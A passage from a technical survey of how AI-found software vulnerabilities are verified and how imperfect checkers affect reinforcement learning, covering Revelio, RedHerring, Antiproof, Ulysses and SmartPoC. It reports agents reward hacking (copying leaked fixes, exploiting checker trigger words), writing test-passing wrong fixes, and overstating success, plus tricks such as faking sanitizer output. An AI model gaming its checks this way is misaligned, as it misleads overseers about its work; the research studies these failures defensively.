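(1 − β)s + α(1 − s) = α + (1 − α − β)s

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, a model's expected reward rises from 0.19 to 0.33 when s improves from 0.2 to 0.4. With a perfect checker it would rise from 0.2 to 0.4, so the errors make the increase 30% smaller. The better model still has the higher expected reward as long as α + β is below 1. When the sum is exactly 1, all models have the same expected reward, and above 1 the worse model has the higher one.

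The formula can help decide how many times to replay a flaky crash. In the earlier example, one input crashes the target in 20% of runs and a harmless one fails in 1%. With one replay, β = 0.8 and α = 0.01, so 19% of the signal is left. With ten replays and a rule that accepts any crash, about 80% is left, which is worth the extra false accepts.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested the effect of such errors on a three-billion-parameter model learning to write Python. They treated the programs' test results as correct and reversed some of them at random. Each row gives the average of five training runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

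| False accepts (α) | False rejects (β) | 1 − α − β | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The model improved when the two error rates summed to less than 1, barely changed when they summed to 1, and lost nearly all its ability when the sum was slightly higher. Rad and colleagues argue that random errors slow learning without changing the level the model eventually reaches, but their runs were too short to confirm this. According to their analysis, the claim does not hold when training includes a common precaution, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The model then settles at an intermediate level that depends on the error rates.

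Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a similar tolerance. They varied each error rate between 5% and 50%. The best average test reward was 0.892 when both rates were 5%, 0.869 when both were 30%, and 0.781 when both were 50%. These figures are somewhat high because they record each run's best point, and nearly all come from a single run per setting. Rad and colleagues conclude from the two rows with a value of 0.3 that false accepts do more harm, but Plesner and colleagues warn that swapping the two rates in their own experiment does not settle which error is worse.

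Models vary greatly in how much noise they tolerate. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% with correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed 30%.

### One false accept in a group of sixteen

Xiaomi used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a training method that compares attempts at the same task with one another. The usual version gives each attempt a score called its advantage:

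advantage = (reward − group mean) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In a group of 16 with two true successes, the mean reward is 2/16 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. Each success has an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = 2.65, and each failure has −0.38.

Suppose all 16 attempts fail but the checker wrongly accepts one. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the false accept receives 0.9375/0.242 = 3.87. That is 46% more than each true success received in the other group, because the formula gives rarer outcomes more weight.

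If the checker had rejected all 16 attempts, every advantage would have been zero. Xiaomi drops such groups, along with those in which every attempt passes, because they provide no training signal. The false accept therefore keeps this group in training, with the wrong input as its only positive example. This matters most for tasks that the model cannot yet solve. With a random false-accept rate of 1%, about 15% of all-fail groups contain at least one false accept, and with a rate of 5%, 56% of them do.

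Xiaomi's formula for programming tasks seems to avoid part of this problem because it subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Xiaomi gives no separate formula for security tasks, which probably use the same one.

| Accepted attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each, usual formula | Advantage of each, mean subtracted only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2.65 | 0.88 |
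| 8 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Without the division, a lone false accept receives only 7% more than each of two true successes. But it still keeps its group in training and is still the only attempt in the group that training encourages.

The effect on training depends on why the checker made the mistake. If it was a random glitch, each wrong attempt was equally likely to benefit, so over many groups the effects cancel out and leave only noise. But if a particular kind of input passes every time, every group containing one pushes the model in the same direction. The model then produces more such inputs, α rises, and the formula for independent errors no longer predicts the outcome.

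### Errors that a model can learn to cause

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such errors into a checker. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, and the checker had the right answers. In one experiment it also accepted any response that contained the word "python", and in another, any response that contained "Certainly".

In the results Gupta and Joshi quote, the model got 85.6% of the sums right with a perfect checker, stopped at 64.3% with "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% with "python". The difference came from what the model wrote around each word. It could begin with "Certainly" and then do the sum properly, but with "python" it began to write computer code followed by an invented result.

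Egashira and colleagues predict which errors are dangerous by averaging the advantage that a perfect checker would have given to all attempts containing the trigger. When the trigger is common at the start, the model collapses if this average is negative. If it is positive, the model improves for a while, then stops because it already earns the full reward. A rare trigger tends to disappear during training if the average is negative, but can spread if it is positive.

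A checker's initial error rate is a poor guide to how well the trained model will perform. In a third experiment, the checker accepted answers that were close to the right one. Egashira and colleagues then narrowed it to accept near misses on only one side, either too high or too low. The narrower checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because they learned to be wrong in a consistent direction.

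Consistent false rejects did much less harm. In the most extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so β was close to 1 at the start. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another learned to confuse the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic, though later than with a perfect checker. A model can learn to avoid a false reject if at least some correct attempts pass.

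This evidence comes from small models and simple arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi's survey covers 46 studies that trained a model. Of these, 44 used a Qwen model and none trained agents on long, multi-step tasks, so applying the results to crash rewards is an extrapolation.

### Where the matching rule goes wrong

Xiaomi's rule wrongly accepts an input when a different flaw causes the same type of error in the same function. Suppose copy_record also copied a name from the record into a second small buffer without checking its length. Either copy would produce a heap-buffer-overflow in copy_record, so an input that triggered one would earn the reward for the other. The rule would also fail to distinguish the five overflows in the JSON reader of shadowsocks-libev, which several finalists in DARPA's competition mistook for one.

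Whether this is a mistake is debatable. The description gives only the error type and the function, and the agent caused that error in that function with an input that triggers a real flaw. This may be good enough for training a model to build triggering inputs, but it would not be enough to confirm a particular bug report.

The rule is weaker in projects that have their own copying routine. If a program copies all its data through one function, that function is the topmost project function in every overflow that occurs during a copy. An agent could then earn the reward for a difficult flaw by triggering the easiest of these overflows. Such an input passes every time, so training can reinforce it. The agent still gets useful practice in building a file that reaches the function, so training would more likely plateau than collapse, with the model becoming good at easy crashes but no longer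 improving on hard ones. Xiaomi could estimate the risk by counting how many distinct OSS-Fuzz flaws in each project share an error type and a topmost function.

False rejects occur when a correct input causes damage that shows up in another function, as in CyberGym's mruby task. The error type can also change. Suppose a program writes one byte at a position taken from the input. If the position is just past the end of a buffer, ASan reports a heap-buffer-overflow. Further away, the write may land in memory that the program has freed, and ASan reports a use after free. Further still, the write may hit an address that does not exist, and the program stops with a segmentation fault.

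Xiaomi's agents have a specific crash to trigger and can keep adjusting the input until it occurs. The models in the arithmetic experiments learned to avoid false rejects in a similar way.

The compiler can cause a false reject that no agent can avoid. To make programs faster, compilers often copy the code of a short function into the function that calls it. If the toy's code were all in one file and built without debugging information, the crash report could list LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput instead of copy_record. If the original report came from a build that kept the two functions separate, all 16 attempts would then fail and Xiaomi would drop the group, which wastes computing time but teaches the model nothing false. If both builds merged the functions, correct inputs would pass, but so would an overflow of the same type anywhere in the merged code. A checker can make the function names match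 by replaying the original input on the new build and using that report as the reference.

Because the rule compares text, the checker must also confirm that the sanitizer wrote that text. Many programs print part of their input in error messages, so an input file could include a fake crash report that the program then prints. It is safer to have the sanitizer write its report to a separate file and to check that the process stopped with an error.

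### Auditing the rewards

Xiaomi found many cases of reward hacking, where an agent earns a reward without doing the intended task. Its coding agents were supposed to repair old versions of programs, but some downloaded a newer version and copied the repair, and others looked up the original discussion of the bug.

Xiaomi responded by removing leftover build files and later commits from the agents' containers and restricting network access. It then had another agent search the prepared environments for shortcuts, closed those the agent found, and repeated this until the agent found none. Throughout training, Xiaomi also audited records of the agents' actions. On programming tasks, a grading model could set an attempt's reward to zero if it confirmed that the agent had used a leaked answer. Xiaomi reports that confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts.

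Xiaomi gives these details mainly for programming, but security tasks have a similar weakness. An agent that copied the published OSS-Fuzz input would pass any replay, because the file is a valid PoV. The crash confirms that the input works, but not that the agent found it independently. Only restrictions on the environment can prevent copying, and only a record of the agent's actions can reveal it.

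The 2% figure includes only the hacking that the audits detected. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show mathematically that the information available during training is in general not enough to detect wrong answers that the checker accepts. A rising reward looks the same whether the model is improving or exploiting the checker's mistakes. They propose auditing some attempts with a more reliable check and using the results to correct the training. In their experiments, partial auditing led to fewer accepted errors and more correct answers.

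The better check can run only some of the time. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their faulty checker and a perfect one. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse took every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. For crash rewards, an auditor could repair only the intended flaw and replay a sample of accepted inputs. Any input that still crashed the program would need a closer look.

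Rajan's audit of existing training data suggests how many wrong answers an automatic check can let through. A coding model had been trained on 5,016 attempts, all of which had passed their tests. Rajan compared 873 of these with the correct fixes by running both on the same inputs, and 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from the correct fix on a case that the bug report described. A language model reviewed those 169 and judged 60 of them wrong, or 6.9% of the 873. Two reviews by different models put the figure at 6.4% if both had to call a fix wrong and 10.5% if one was enough, but no person checked the labels.

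An error rate of this size doesn't always affect what a model learns. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The model did not learn to exploit the gaps in the tests during that run.

A more capable model might have done so. Rajan also asked two models to write wrong fixes that would pass the tests for 49 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs. Both models faced the same tests, so an audit with a weaker model, or early in training, can miss errors that the trained model can later exploit.

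## Revelio: checking an AI agent's guesses by running them

Xiaomi's checker compares each crash with one that OSS-Fuzz has already recorded, and CyberGym's needs a fixed version of the program. A tool that searches for new flaws has neither, so it can only build an input for each suspected flaw and see whether a sanitizer reports an error. *REVELIO* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the University of California, Berkeley, that does this for C and C++ programs. A cheap language model guesses where the flaws are, and a stronger one tries to build a PoV for the best guesses. Revelio reports a flaw only if the PoV triggers a sanitizer again in a new run.

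### From a guess to a report

Revelio reads every source file outside the test directories. A simple analysis lists the function parameters that the code seems to use without checking. Claude Haiku 4.5 then goes through each file several times, looking at the whole file, the unchecked parameters and individual functions, and lists possible flaws. Hou and colleagues deliberately collect too many guesses, because the next stage can discard wrong guesses but cannot recover flaws that this stage missed.

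For the toy program, a guess might be that copy_record overflows its buffer when the length byte is above 8, and that ASan should detect this. The model merges duplicate guesses and drops those that an earlier check in the code rules out. Revelio then finds which of the project's existing harnesses include each suspected function, and ranks the remaining guesses by reachability, severity and confidence.

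Claude Sonnet 4.6 takes the highest-ranked guesses one at a time. It reads the harness, works out the input format and writes a Python script that generates the input file. A validation tool runs the harness on the file with a sanitizer and returns the output. If nothing crashes, the model revises the script and tries again, up to five times by default. In the toy example, the first file might have a length byte of 16 followed by only ten bytes. The function would reject the record without an error, and the model could reread the length check and add the missing six bytes.

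When the model submits its final input, ordinary code runs the input again in a fresh process and looks for the sanitizer's report. This check rejects submissions that rest on a misread log, an old crash or an unsupported claim of success.

Revelio counts any sanitizer error as confirmation, so the crash may come from a different flaw than the one the model guessed. This matters less than in CyberGym, because an unexpected new flaw is still worth reporting. But the report could then give the wrong cause, which is one reason for a person to read it before sending it.

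### Why the input must come from outside

Revelio accepts a PoV only if it enters the program through a surface that an outsider can reach. An agent may not call private functions, change the program's memory with a debugger, edit the source code or assume privileged access to the machine.

This rule excludes crashes that happen only because a caller broke a function's contract, meaning the conditions its callers must meet. For example, `copy_record` requires `in` to point to at least `len` bytes. The call `copy_record(NULL, 5)` breaks that contract. It passes the length check and then crashes when the function reads the first byte through the null pointer. ASan would report this crash every time, but no file can make the toy's harness pass a null pointer with a length of 5, so an attacker who controls only the file cannot cause it.

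Revelio treats the project's own harnesses as entry points for outside input, so passing this test is weaker evidence than crashing the finished program with a file.

### Nineteen new flaws for $300

Hou and colleagues ran Revelio on seven randomly chosen projects that OSS-Fuzz had tested for five to eight years. Revelio requested five guesses per source file and found 19 previously unknown memory flaws, all of which the researchers checked by hand.

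| Project | Purpose | Lines of code | New flaws | Cost of guessing | Cost of confirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNSMasq | network services | 25,000 | 1 | $14.49 | $36.96 |
| OpenEXR | images | 58,000 | 2 | $9.58 | $24.43 |
| assimp | 3D models | 125,000 | 1 | $11.89 | $30.32 |
| cairo | 2D graphics | 176,000 | 5 | $11.09 | $28.28 |
| The Sleuth Kit | digital forensics | 218,000 | 3 | $17.59 | $44.86 |
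| libheif | images | 559,000 | 5 | $8.16 | $20.80 |
| Poppler | PDF files | 911,000 | 2 | $11.70 | $29.85 |

The median run took 65 minutes. Confirmation accounted for 72% of the cost, even though Revelio tried to confirm only the best guesses. Maintainers fixed ten of the flaws within about two weeks, and the other nine were in three projects whose maintainers had not yet replied. One of the OpenEXR flaws had been in the library for ten years. An input that triggers it must pass through several layers of parsing and then contain a long entry followed by one that is too short, a combination that random changes rarely produce.

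Revelio also confirmed 16 null pointer crashes, which the researchers reported as ordinary bugs because such crashes rarely have serious security consequences. They left out memory leaks and cases where the program ran out of memory for the same reason. They estimate that about half of the 19 flaws they reported as vulnerabilities are low severity.

### Comparison with general coding agents

Hou and colleagues also tested Revelio on 100 CyberGym projects, each with one known memory flaw. They compared it with Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Sorcar, another agent from Berkeley. They told each system which file contained the flaw but did not describe the flaw.

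| System | Flaws claimed | Flaws confirmed | Known flaws found | Cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revelio | 175 | 175 | 69% | $9.10 |
| Claude Code | 107 | 55 | 53% | $16.20 |
| Codex | 97 | 39 | 39% | $8.96 |
| Sorcar | 43 | 31 | 31% | $6.27 |

Hou and colleagues emphasise that Revelio had no false positives, but its design almost guarantees this result. They counted a claim as false if its PoV failed when they re-ran it, and Revelio discards such claims before reporting anything. The false-positive count does not measure how many of the 175 crashes a maintainer would consider vulnerabilities.

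Some of Revelio's lead may come from spending more. Multiplying the last column by the number of confirmed flaws gives total spending of about $1,590 for Revelio, $890 for Claude Code, $350 for Codex and $190 for Sorcar. Claude Code's model also refused about 60% of the tasks, and the researchers repeated those with an older model.

A smaller test gives better evidence for the design, because it used Claude Sonnet 4.6 throughout. When the instructions only described the two stages, 22% of the agent's claims were false, and it found 60% of the known flaws. When a program enforced the stages and the final re-run, there were no false claims, and the agent found 80% of the known flaws.

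### The cost of confirming a guess

In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology compared how long AI agents spend guessing at flaws and confirming them. They analysed 300 runs in which agents using Qwen3.8-Flash looked for flaws in OSS-Fuzz projects. The agents made 9,551 guesses, tried to confirm 7,301 of them and abandoned 4,576 of these attempts (63%) without reaching a conclusion. On average, confirming a guess took 11.1 times as long as making one. A language model classified the steps as guessing or confirming and counted unclear steps as confirming, so the true ratio may be somewhat lower.

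In the main experiment, agents submitted inputs to a verification server, which copied each input into a fresh container without network access and ran the harness on it. The server counted a report from ASan, MSan or UBSan, a segmentation fault, or an abort as a crash, but not timeouts, memory leaks or runs that the system killed. Excluding these makes the verdicts more repeatable, but it also rejects some real flaws that let an attacker make a program hang.

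The server returns only whether the input crashed the program and how many distinct crashes the agent has found so far. It distinguishes crashes by a signature made up of the sanitizer, the error type and the top three functions on the call stack, ignoring those that belong to the sanitizer or the C library. After the session, a separate program replays every saved input, and the final score is the number of distinct signatures that recur. As in DARPA's competition, signatures give only an approximate count of flaws.

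### Code planted to waste an agent's time

Because agents cannot confirm all their guesses, Zhang and colleagues asked whether developers could hide a project's unknown flaws from attackers' agents by giving the agents more false leads. Their tool, RedHerring, adds code that looks vulnerable but never runs. Each decoy imitates the path from input to crash in a published vulnerability, but a condition that no input can satisfy blocks the path.

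The condition must be easy for the developers to check and hard for an agent to rule out. One version uses a number N, the product of two secret primes, and lets the program continue only if the input x satisfies

x² ≡ A (mod N)

which means that x² and A leave the same remainder when divided by N. The developers choose an A for which this is impossible. With the primes 7 and 11, for example, N is 77 and A could be 6. A square number always leaves a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7, and 6 is not on that list, so no x works. Anyone who knows the factor 7 can see this at once. Anyone who knows only N has to factor it or try every x, which is easy for 77 but not feasible for the 2,048-bit numbers in the experiment.

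Zhang and colleagues put five decoys into each of 70 program versions from 33 projects. Five models then searched the versions with and without decoys, for up to three hours each. The decoys reduced confirmed crashes by amounts ranging from 38.7% for GLM-5.3 to 60.4% for Qwen3.8-Flash. Since the time limits were the same, each confirmed crash took roughly 1.6 to 2.5 times as much searching. The agents spent between 31% and 52% of their output on the decoys.

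None of the decoys could produce a false accept, because their dangerous code never runs. They did harm only by taking up time that the agents needed to confirm real flaws. In one run on libxml2, Qwen3.8-Flash identified a path as a possible red herring but kept returning to it and submitted five inputs, none of which caused a crash.

Warning the agent about possible decoys in its instructions helped only partly. Decoys still reduced the number of flaws Qwen3.8-Flash found by 37.2%. The warning also made it find fewer flaws in the unchanged programs, presumably because it dismissed some real flaws as decoys.

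The study ran each configuration only once and did not include Claude or GPT models because they refused the task. The rules banned fuzzers, which do not choose targets by reading code, so they would probably lose less time to decoys. Using RedHerring would also waste the time of outside researchers trying to help a project and increase the project's source code by about 14%.

### Real flaws that go unreported

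A tool that reports only what it can confirm misses any real flaw whose PoV is too hard for it to build. Revelio missed 31% of the known flaws in the CyberGym test, but some of these may never have been among its guesses. A test on ten projects shows the effect of confirmation more clearly. In both versions of the test, Haiku made the guesses, and the published success rates imply that 32 went forward for confirmation. With Sonnet building the PoVs, Revelio confirmed 17 flaws and found 90% of the known ones. With Haiku building them, it confirmed three and found 30%. Most of the real flaws were therefore probably among the guesses both times, but Haiku, the weaker model, could not confirm many of them.

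This is a good reason to keep unconfirmed guesses and try them again with a better model. Allowing more attempts may not help as much. Confirmed flaws fell from 17 to 13 when the limit rose from five attempts per guess to ten. The drop is probably due to chance, and it shows how uncertain results from ten projects are.

In *AnyPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured such misses directly by giving agents bug reports already known to be genuine or false. AnyPoC checks a report against the code and tries to build a PoV. A separate agent, which cannot see the earlier reasoning, then re-runs the PoV in a fresh environment and judges the result. The test included 96 genuine reports and 96 false ones from seven projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL.

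| System | Genuine reports with a valid PoV | False reports rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AnyPoC with Claude Opus 4.5 | 62 of 96 | 82 of 96 |
| AnyPoC with GPT-5.2-Codex | 61 of 96 | 92 of 96 |
| Claude Code alone | 43 of 96 | 4 of 96 |
| Codex alone | 47 of 96 | 14 of 96 |

AnyPoC failed to prove about a third of the genuine bugs, and about half of the 48 that people had reported (24 with Claude and 22 with GPT). The second figure is probably a better estimate of its miss rate, because the other 48 genuine reports came from AnyPoC's own search and may over-represent bugs it could prove. It also accepted some false reports, because it handles bugs that no sanitizer detects and leaves the final judgement to a language model. In a larger search, Zhao and colleagues used it to help three people reduce about 2,700 reports to 121 new bugs, 108 of which developers have confirmed.

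A model can explain a flaw correctly and still fail to trigger it. Zeng, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *PBFuzz*, distinguish between reaching the faulty code and creating the conditions that make it fail. In one libxml2 overflow, a function has to call itself about ten levels deep before its buffer fills up. A general coding agent correctly explained the overflow but kept submitting long, flat lists, and it stopped after 15 inputs. Given 30 minutes per flaw, the team's own tool, which writes generators that try many variations of an input, still triggered fewer than half of 129 known flaws.

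More time does not always solve the problem either. In *Execution-State-Aware LLM Reasoning for Automated Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation*, Li, Che and colleagues (2026) describe a flaw in the media software GPAC. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no PoV for it in 74 rounds, with no limit on spending. Their own agent found one after receiving feedback on which conditions in the code its inputs had failed to meet.

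Human researchers publish many flaws without this kind of evidence. *Ulysses* (2026), a paper on web applications, estimates that about half of a sample of real security advisories lacked a proof of exploit. Some researchers may have kept their proof private, but a strict PoV rule would have delayed or blocked the advisories from those who had none.

### Replay in deployed software

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, published in May 2026, describes a similar process for Firefox. Mozilla had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 to find flaws by reading code, but too many of the reports were wrong. It then extended its fuzzing infrastructure with a system in which agents write and run test cases. The system discards suspected flaws that the agents cannot reproduce. Many agents work in parallel on temporary virtual machines, each searching one file.

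Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It usually rates bugs without building an attack. If ASan reports a use after free or an out-of-bounds access that normal browsing could trigger, Mozilla assumes that an attacker could exploit the bug with enough effort. This leaves more time to find and fix other bugs, though some of the 180 may be impossible to exploit in practice.

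Mozilla also differs from Revelio in what it lets an agent change. Firefox runs web content in a restricted process, called a sandbox, to limit the damage if an attacker takes it over. When an agent looks for a way out of the sandbox, Mozilla lets it change Firefox's source code, as long as the changed code runs only inside the restricted process. Revelio would forbid this, but a sandbox escape starts with the attacker already controlling that process, so the change only simulates what the attacker could do.

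A reproduced flaw can still be less serious than the model rated it. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers, most of them from outside firms, examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real but agreed with the rating for only 1,094 (62.4%). This human review is slow. According to the security company VulnCheck, only 9.8% of the project's findings had reached a maintainer after five months.

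For the Linux kernel, OpenAI required a working exploit, a higher standard of proof than Revelio's. In OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, a single run validated 948 flaws that let a local user gain greater privileges, and generated patches for them. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw, compared with $16 for Revelio, though the targets and the proof required both differ. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 kernel flaws and developed 948 working exploits. If the exploits all came from those 1,724 flaws, requiring an exploit instead of a reproduction excluded 45% of the flaws.

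## Antiproof and SmartPoC: confirming flaws that do not crash

Revelio and Mozilla's agents rely mostly on sanitizers to recognise a failure. A sanitizer reports nothing when a web service does not check who is requesting a document, or when a payment program credits the wrong account. In both cases the program keeps running and sends a normal reply.

Suppose a small service stores private notes:

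```python
def read_note(user, note_id):
    note = notes[note_id]
    return note.text      # flaw: never compares note.owner with user
```

If Bob asks for one of Alice's notes by its number, he gets it. To detect this flaw, the oracle must include the rule that only a note's owner may read it, which the code doesn't contain. An out-of-bounds write is an error in any program, but the reply to Bob would be correct if the developers had intended the notes to be public.

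### A secret that changes on every run

A checker can test the rule by putting a random value in one of Alice's notes and running a test program that has only Bob's account:

```python
secret = secrets.token_hex(16)       # 128 random bits, new on every run
note_id = create_note(owner="alice", text=secret)
answer = run_test(account="bob", note_id=note_id)
confirmed = (answer == secret)
```

The PoV for such a flaw is usually a short program, because it has to log in, send requests and read the replies. If the secret were always "hello", the program could print "hello" without contacting the service. With a new 128-bit secret for each run, a guess succeeds about once in 3.4 × 10^38 attempts, and an answer left in a log or cache by an earlier run no longer matches. DARPA's referee also used fresh values for its secret-memory proof in 2016.

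When a checker accepts a file as evidence, one left over from an earlier attempt can also cause a false accept. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a checker for server-side JavaScript that looks for a marker file to confirm one class of flaw. It deletes any existing marker file before each attempt.

A fresh secret is still weak evidence if the test can get it without exploiting the flaw. A test that runs on the same machine as the notes service might read the database file directly, and one that has Alice's password could log in as her. The checker therefore has to run the test on a separate machine or in a separate container, with only Bob's password.

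### One verifier for each capability

*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the University of California, Berkeley, that uses this kind of check on a large scale. The system searches source code for patterns typical of known flaws, then tries to prove each candidate in two ways.

The first proof runs on a modified copy of the program. For flaws that a sanitizer cannot detect, Antiproof adds an assertion that crashes the program if the program breaks the relevant rule. In the notes service, the assertion would be a line before the return that stops the program unless `note.owner == user`. The flaw then causes a crash, which the checker can replay like any other. But each candidate flaw needs its own assertion, and a badly chosen one produces a wrong verdict.

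The second proof, which the researchers call a proof of exploitability, runs on an unmodified copy, installed as a real user might install it. Beside it runs a verifier, a small trusted program that checks for one thing an attacker might gain. There are six kinds:

| Capability | What the verifier prepares | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Read a protected file | a file containing a secret | the test returns the secret |
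| Write a file | a secret, which it gives to the test | the secret appears in a file that did not exist before |
| Run code on the server | a script that writes a secret to a file | the secret appears in that file |
| Make the server contact another machine | a listener, and a secret for the test to pass on | the secret reaches the listener from the server |
| Get past a login | a gateway that returns a secret to anyone who reaches a protected page without logging in | the test's output contains the secret |
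| Stop the service | a check that the service is working | the service crashes, hangs or stops responding |

In the first row, the test must not have access to the secret beforehand. In the second and fourth, it does, so the verifier must check that the target itself wrote the file or sent the message. The last row involves no secret, and a service that fails for an unrelated reason could presumably pass.

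These verifiers check the outcome, so they work regardless of what kind of flaw caused it. The one for running code covers nine of the ten weakness types on a 2025 list of those most exploited in practice. People therefore review the verifiers and the test installations instead of every finding. They can reuse each installation for many candidates, but each project and configuration needs a new one, which is probably more work than checking six short programs.

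A language model audits each installation before any proof runs. It checks that the version and settings match the report, that the installation works, and that an outsider can reach the affected component. It also checks for what Shakevsky and colleagues call "proof authority", which means that the target or operating system must produce the evidence and the test program cannot produce it alone.

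### From 17,574 candidates to 510 proofs

Shakevsky and colleagues ran Antiproof on 50 widely used open-source projects with 136 million lines of code, and it found 17,574 candidates. The crash check accepted proofs for 1,212 of them, and the capability verifiers accepted 510. The scan cost $2,828, or about $5.55 per accepted proof of exploitability.

The share that passed the stricter check varied widely:

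| Project | Purpose | Crash check | Capability verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | operating system | 190 | 65 |
| FreeBSD | operating system | 180 | 3 |
| vLLM | running language models | 56 | 49 |
| QEMU | emulating computers | 36 | 0 |
| Tomcat | web server for Java | 34 | 32 |

Some of the flaws that failed the stricter check may be useless to an attacker. Others may be exploitable in ways the AI agent could not work out, particularly if an attack requires several flaws together, and the totals do not show how many flaws fall into each group.

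The researchers selected 100 findings for manual review and disclosure, and have so far received 12 CVE numbers (identifiers for publicly recorded flaws). They do not report how many of the 100 the reviewers rejected, so the verifiers' false-accept rate is unknown. In a separate test, Antiproof found 64 of 66 known flaws. A finding counted if it matched the known flaw, so this test measures how well Antiproof searches, not how often its verifiers accept false findings.

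A verifier's result can also be correct for the test installation but not hold for real deployments. Antiproof uses language models to infer from a project's documentation how people deploy it and whom they trust. If the documentation is unclear, the test may give the attacker access that no outsider would have. Some programs are hard to install realistically because they need special hardware or another company's login service. Antiproof does not cover cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser, because an attacker may control the code in the browser anyway. It also has no verifier for faulty payment rules, so an expert would have to write and review one.

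### The right secret through the wrong flaw

*Ulysses*, from Carnegie Mellon University, applies the same idea to web applications. Its oracle checks for eight effects, including reading or changing database records and gaining administrator rights. The agent runs on one machine, and the application and oracle run on another. Network rules prevent the agent's machine from contacting the oracle's listeners, so any message that reaches them must have come from the application. When the agent submits a value, the oracle reports only whether it is correct.

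The researchers compared the oracle with the agents' own claims of success on a set of artificial test cases. Only 42.2% of claims by the full system's agents were correct, and 19.3% of those by a simpler agent with the same tools. The oracle's precision was 100% "by construction", which means that, like Revelio's lack of false positives, it follows from the design and was not measured separately. On 25 real applications with published flaws, Ulysses proved ten flaws with the public advisory and four without it. The researchers inspected and re-ran every proof.

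*Ulysses* calls its oracle "mechanism blind" because it confirms the effect, not the flaw behind it. Bob might get Alice's secret through a faulty search page while `read_note` works correctly. The verdict "Bob can read Alice's notes" would be right, but it would not confirm a report about `read_note`. When Ulysses tests a particular advisory, it therefore also checks that the successful request used the right page, kind of input and login conditions. Without an advisory, it accepts any flaw that produces the effect.

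Two benchmarks handle this differently. *ExploitGym* (2026) requires the agent to retrieve a fresh secret, then asks an AI judge whether the agent used the intended flaw or an easier one. *ExploitBench* (2026) uses a deterministic check for each stage instead of a model judge. Some of these checks use fresh challenges, and one compares the program's behaviour with that of reference builds.

### SmartPoC: from a report to an executable test

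Faulty payment rules are common in smart contracts, which can hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Their owners often cannot change the code after publishing it, so they look for flaws beforehand with tools that read the code without running it. These tools raise many false alarms. *SmartPoC* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries to turn each warning into a test that runs.

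SmartPoC picks out the functions that the warning refers to, choosing only from a list of functions that exist in the code. It then adds related functions that a test may need. For example, testing a withdrawal usually requires making a deposit first. A language model, DeepSeek-R1 by default, then writes the test for Foundry, a tool that runs contracts on a simulated blockchain. Ordinary code corrects outdated library references and removes functions in the test that duplicate those in the contract. If the test fails to compile or run, the model receives the error messages and tries again, with a limit of five attempts.

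A test that runs without errors shows only that the sequence of calls is possible. To find out whether anything forbidden happened, SmartPoC compares the contract's state before and after the attack. Chen and colleagues give the example of a contract that records who owns each digital collectible in a set, where a missing check lets anyone become the owner of any item. The test would look up the owner of item 7, have the attacker, Bob, call the flawed function, and look up the owner again. If the owner has changed from Alice to Bob, that is evidence of the flaw, even if Bob has not made any money yet.

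A model chooses which public values to compare and adds the lookups to the test. After the run, SmartPoC reads the values from the test's log and calculates the difference. If there is one, a model decides whether it is evidence of the reported flaw, because a change of owner may be legitimate. If Alice had sold item 7 to Bob, for example, the lookups would show the same change.

SmartPoC's verdict depends partly on model judgement, because a model chooses the values and decides what the change in them means. Chen and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because the values come from a real run. SmartPoC compares values within a single run, so unlike CyberGym's differential check, it doesn't need a patched version of the code.

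### What the 98% measures

Chen and colleagues tested SmartPoC on 139 flaws from a public benchmark and 428 serious flaws from commercial audits. They also repaired all 139 benchmark flaws and 100 of the audited ones without changing the reports, leaving 239 false reports. Two security experts independently judged the outcomes.

| Test set | Reports | Tests that ran | Confirmed by SmartPoC | Correct confirmations |
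|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 139 | 137 | 119 | 117 (98.32%) |
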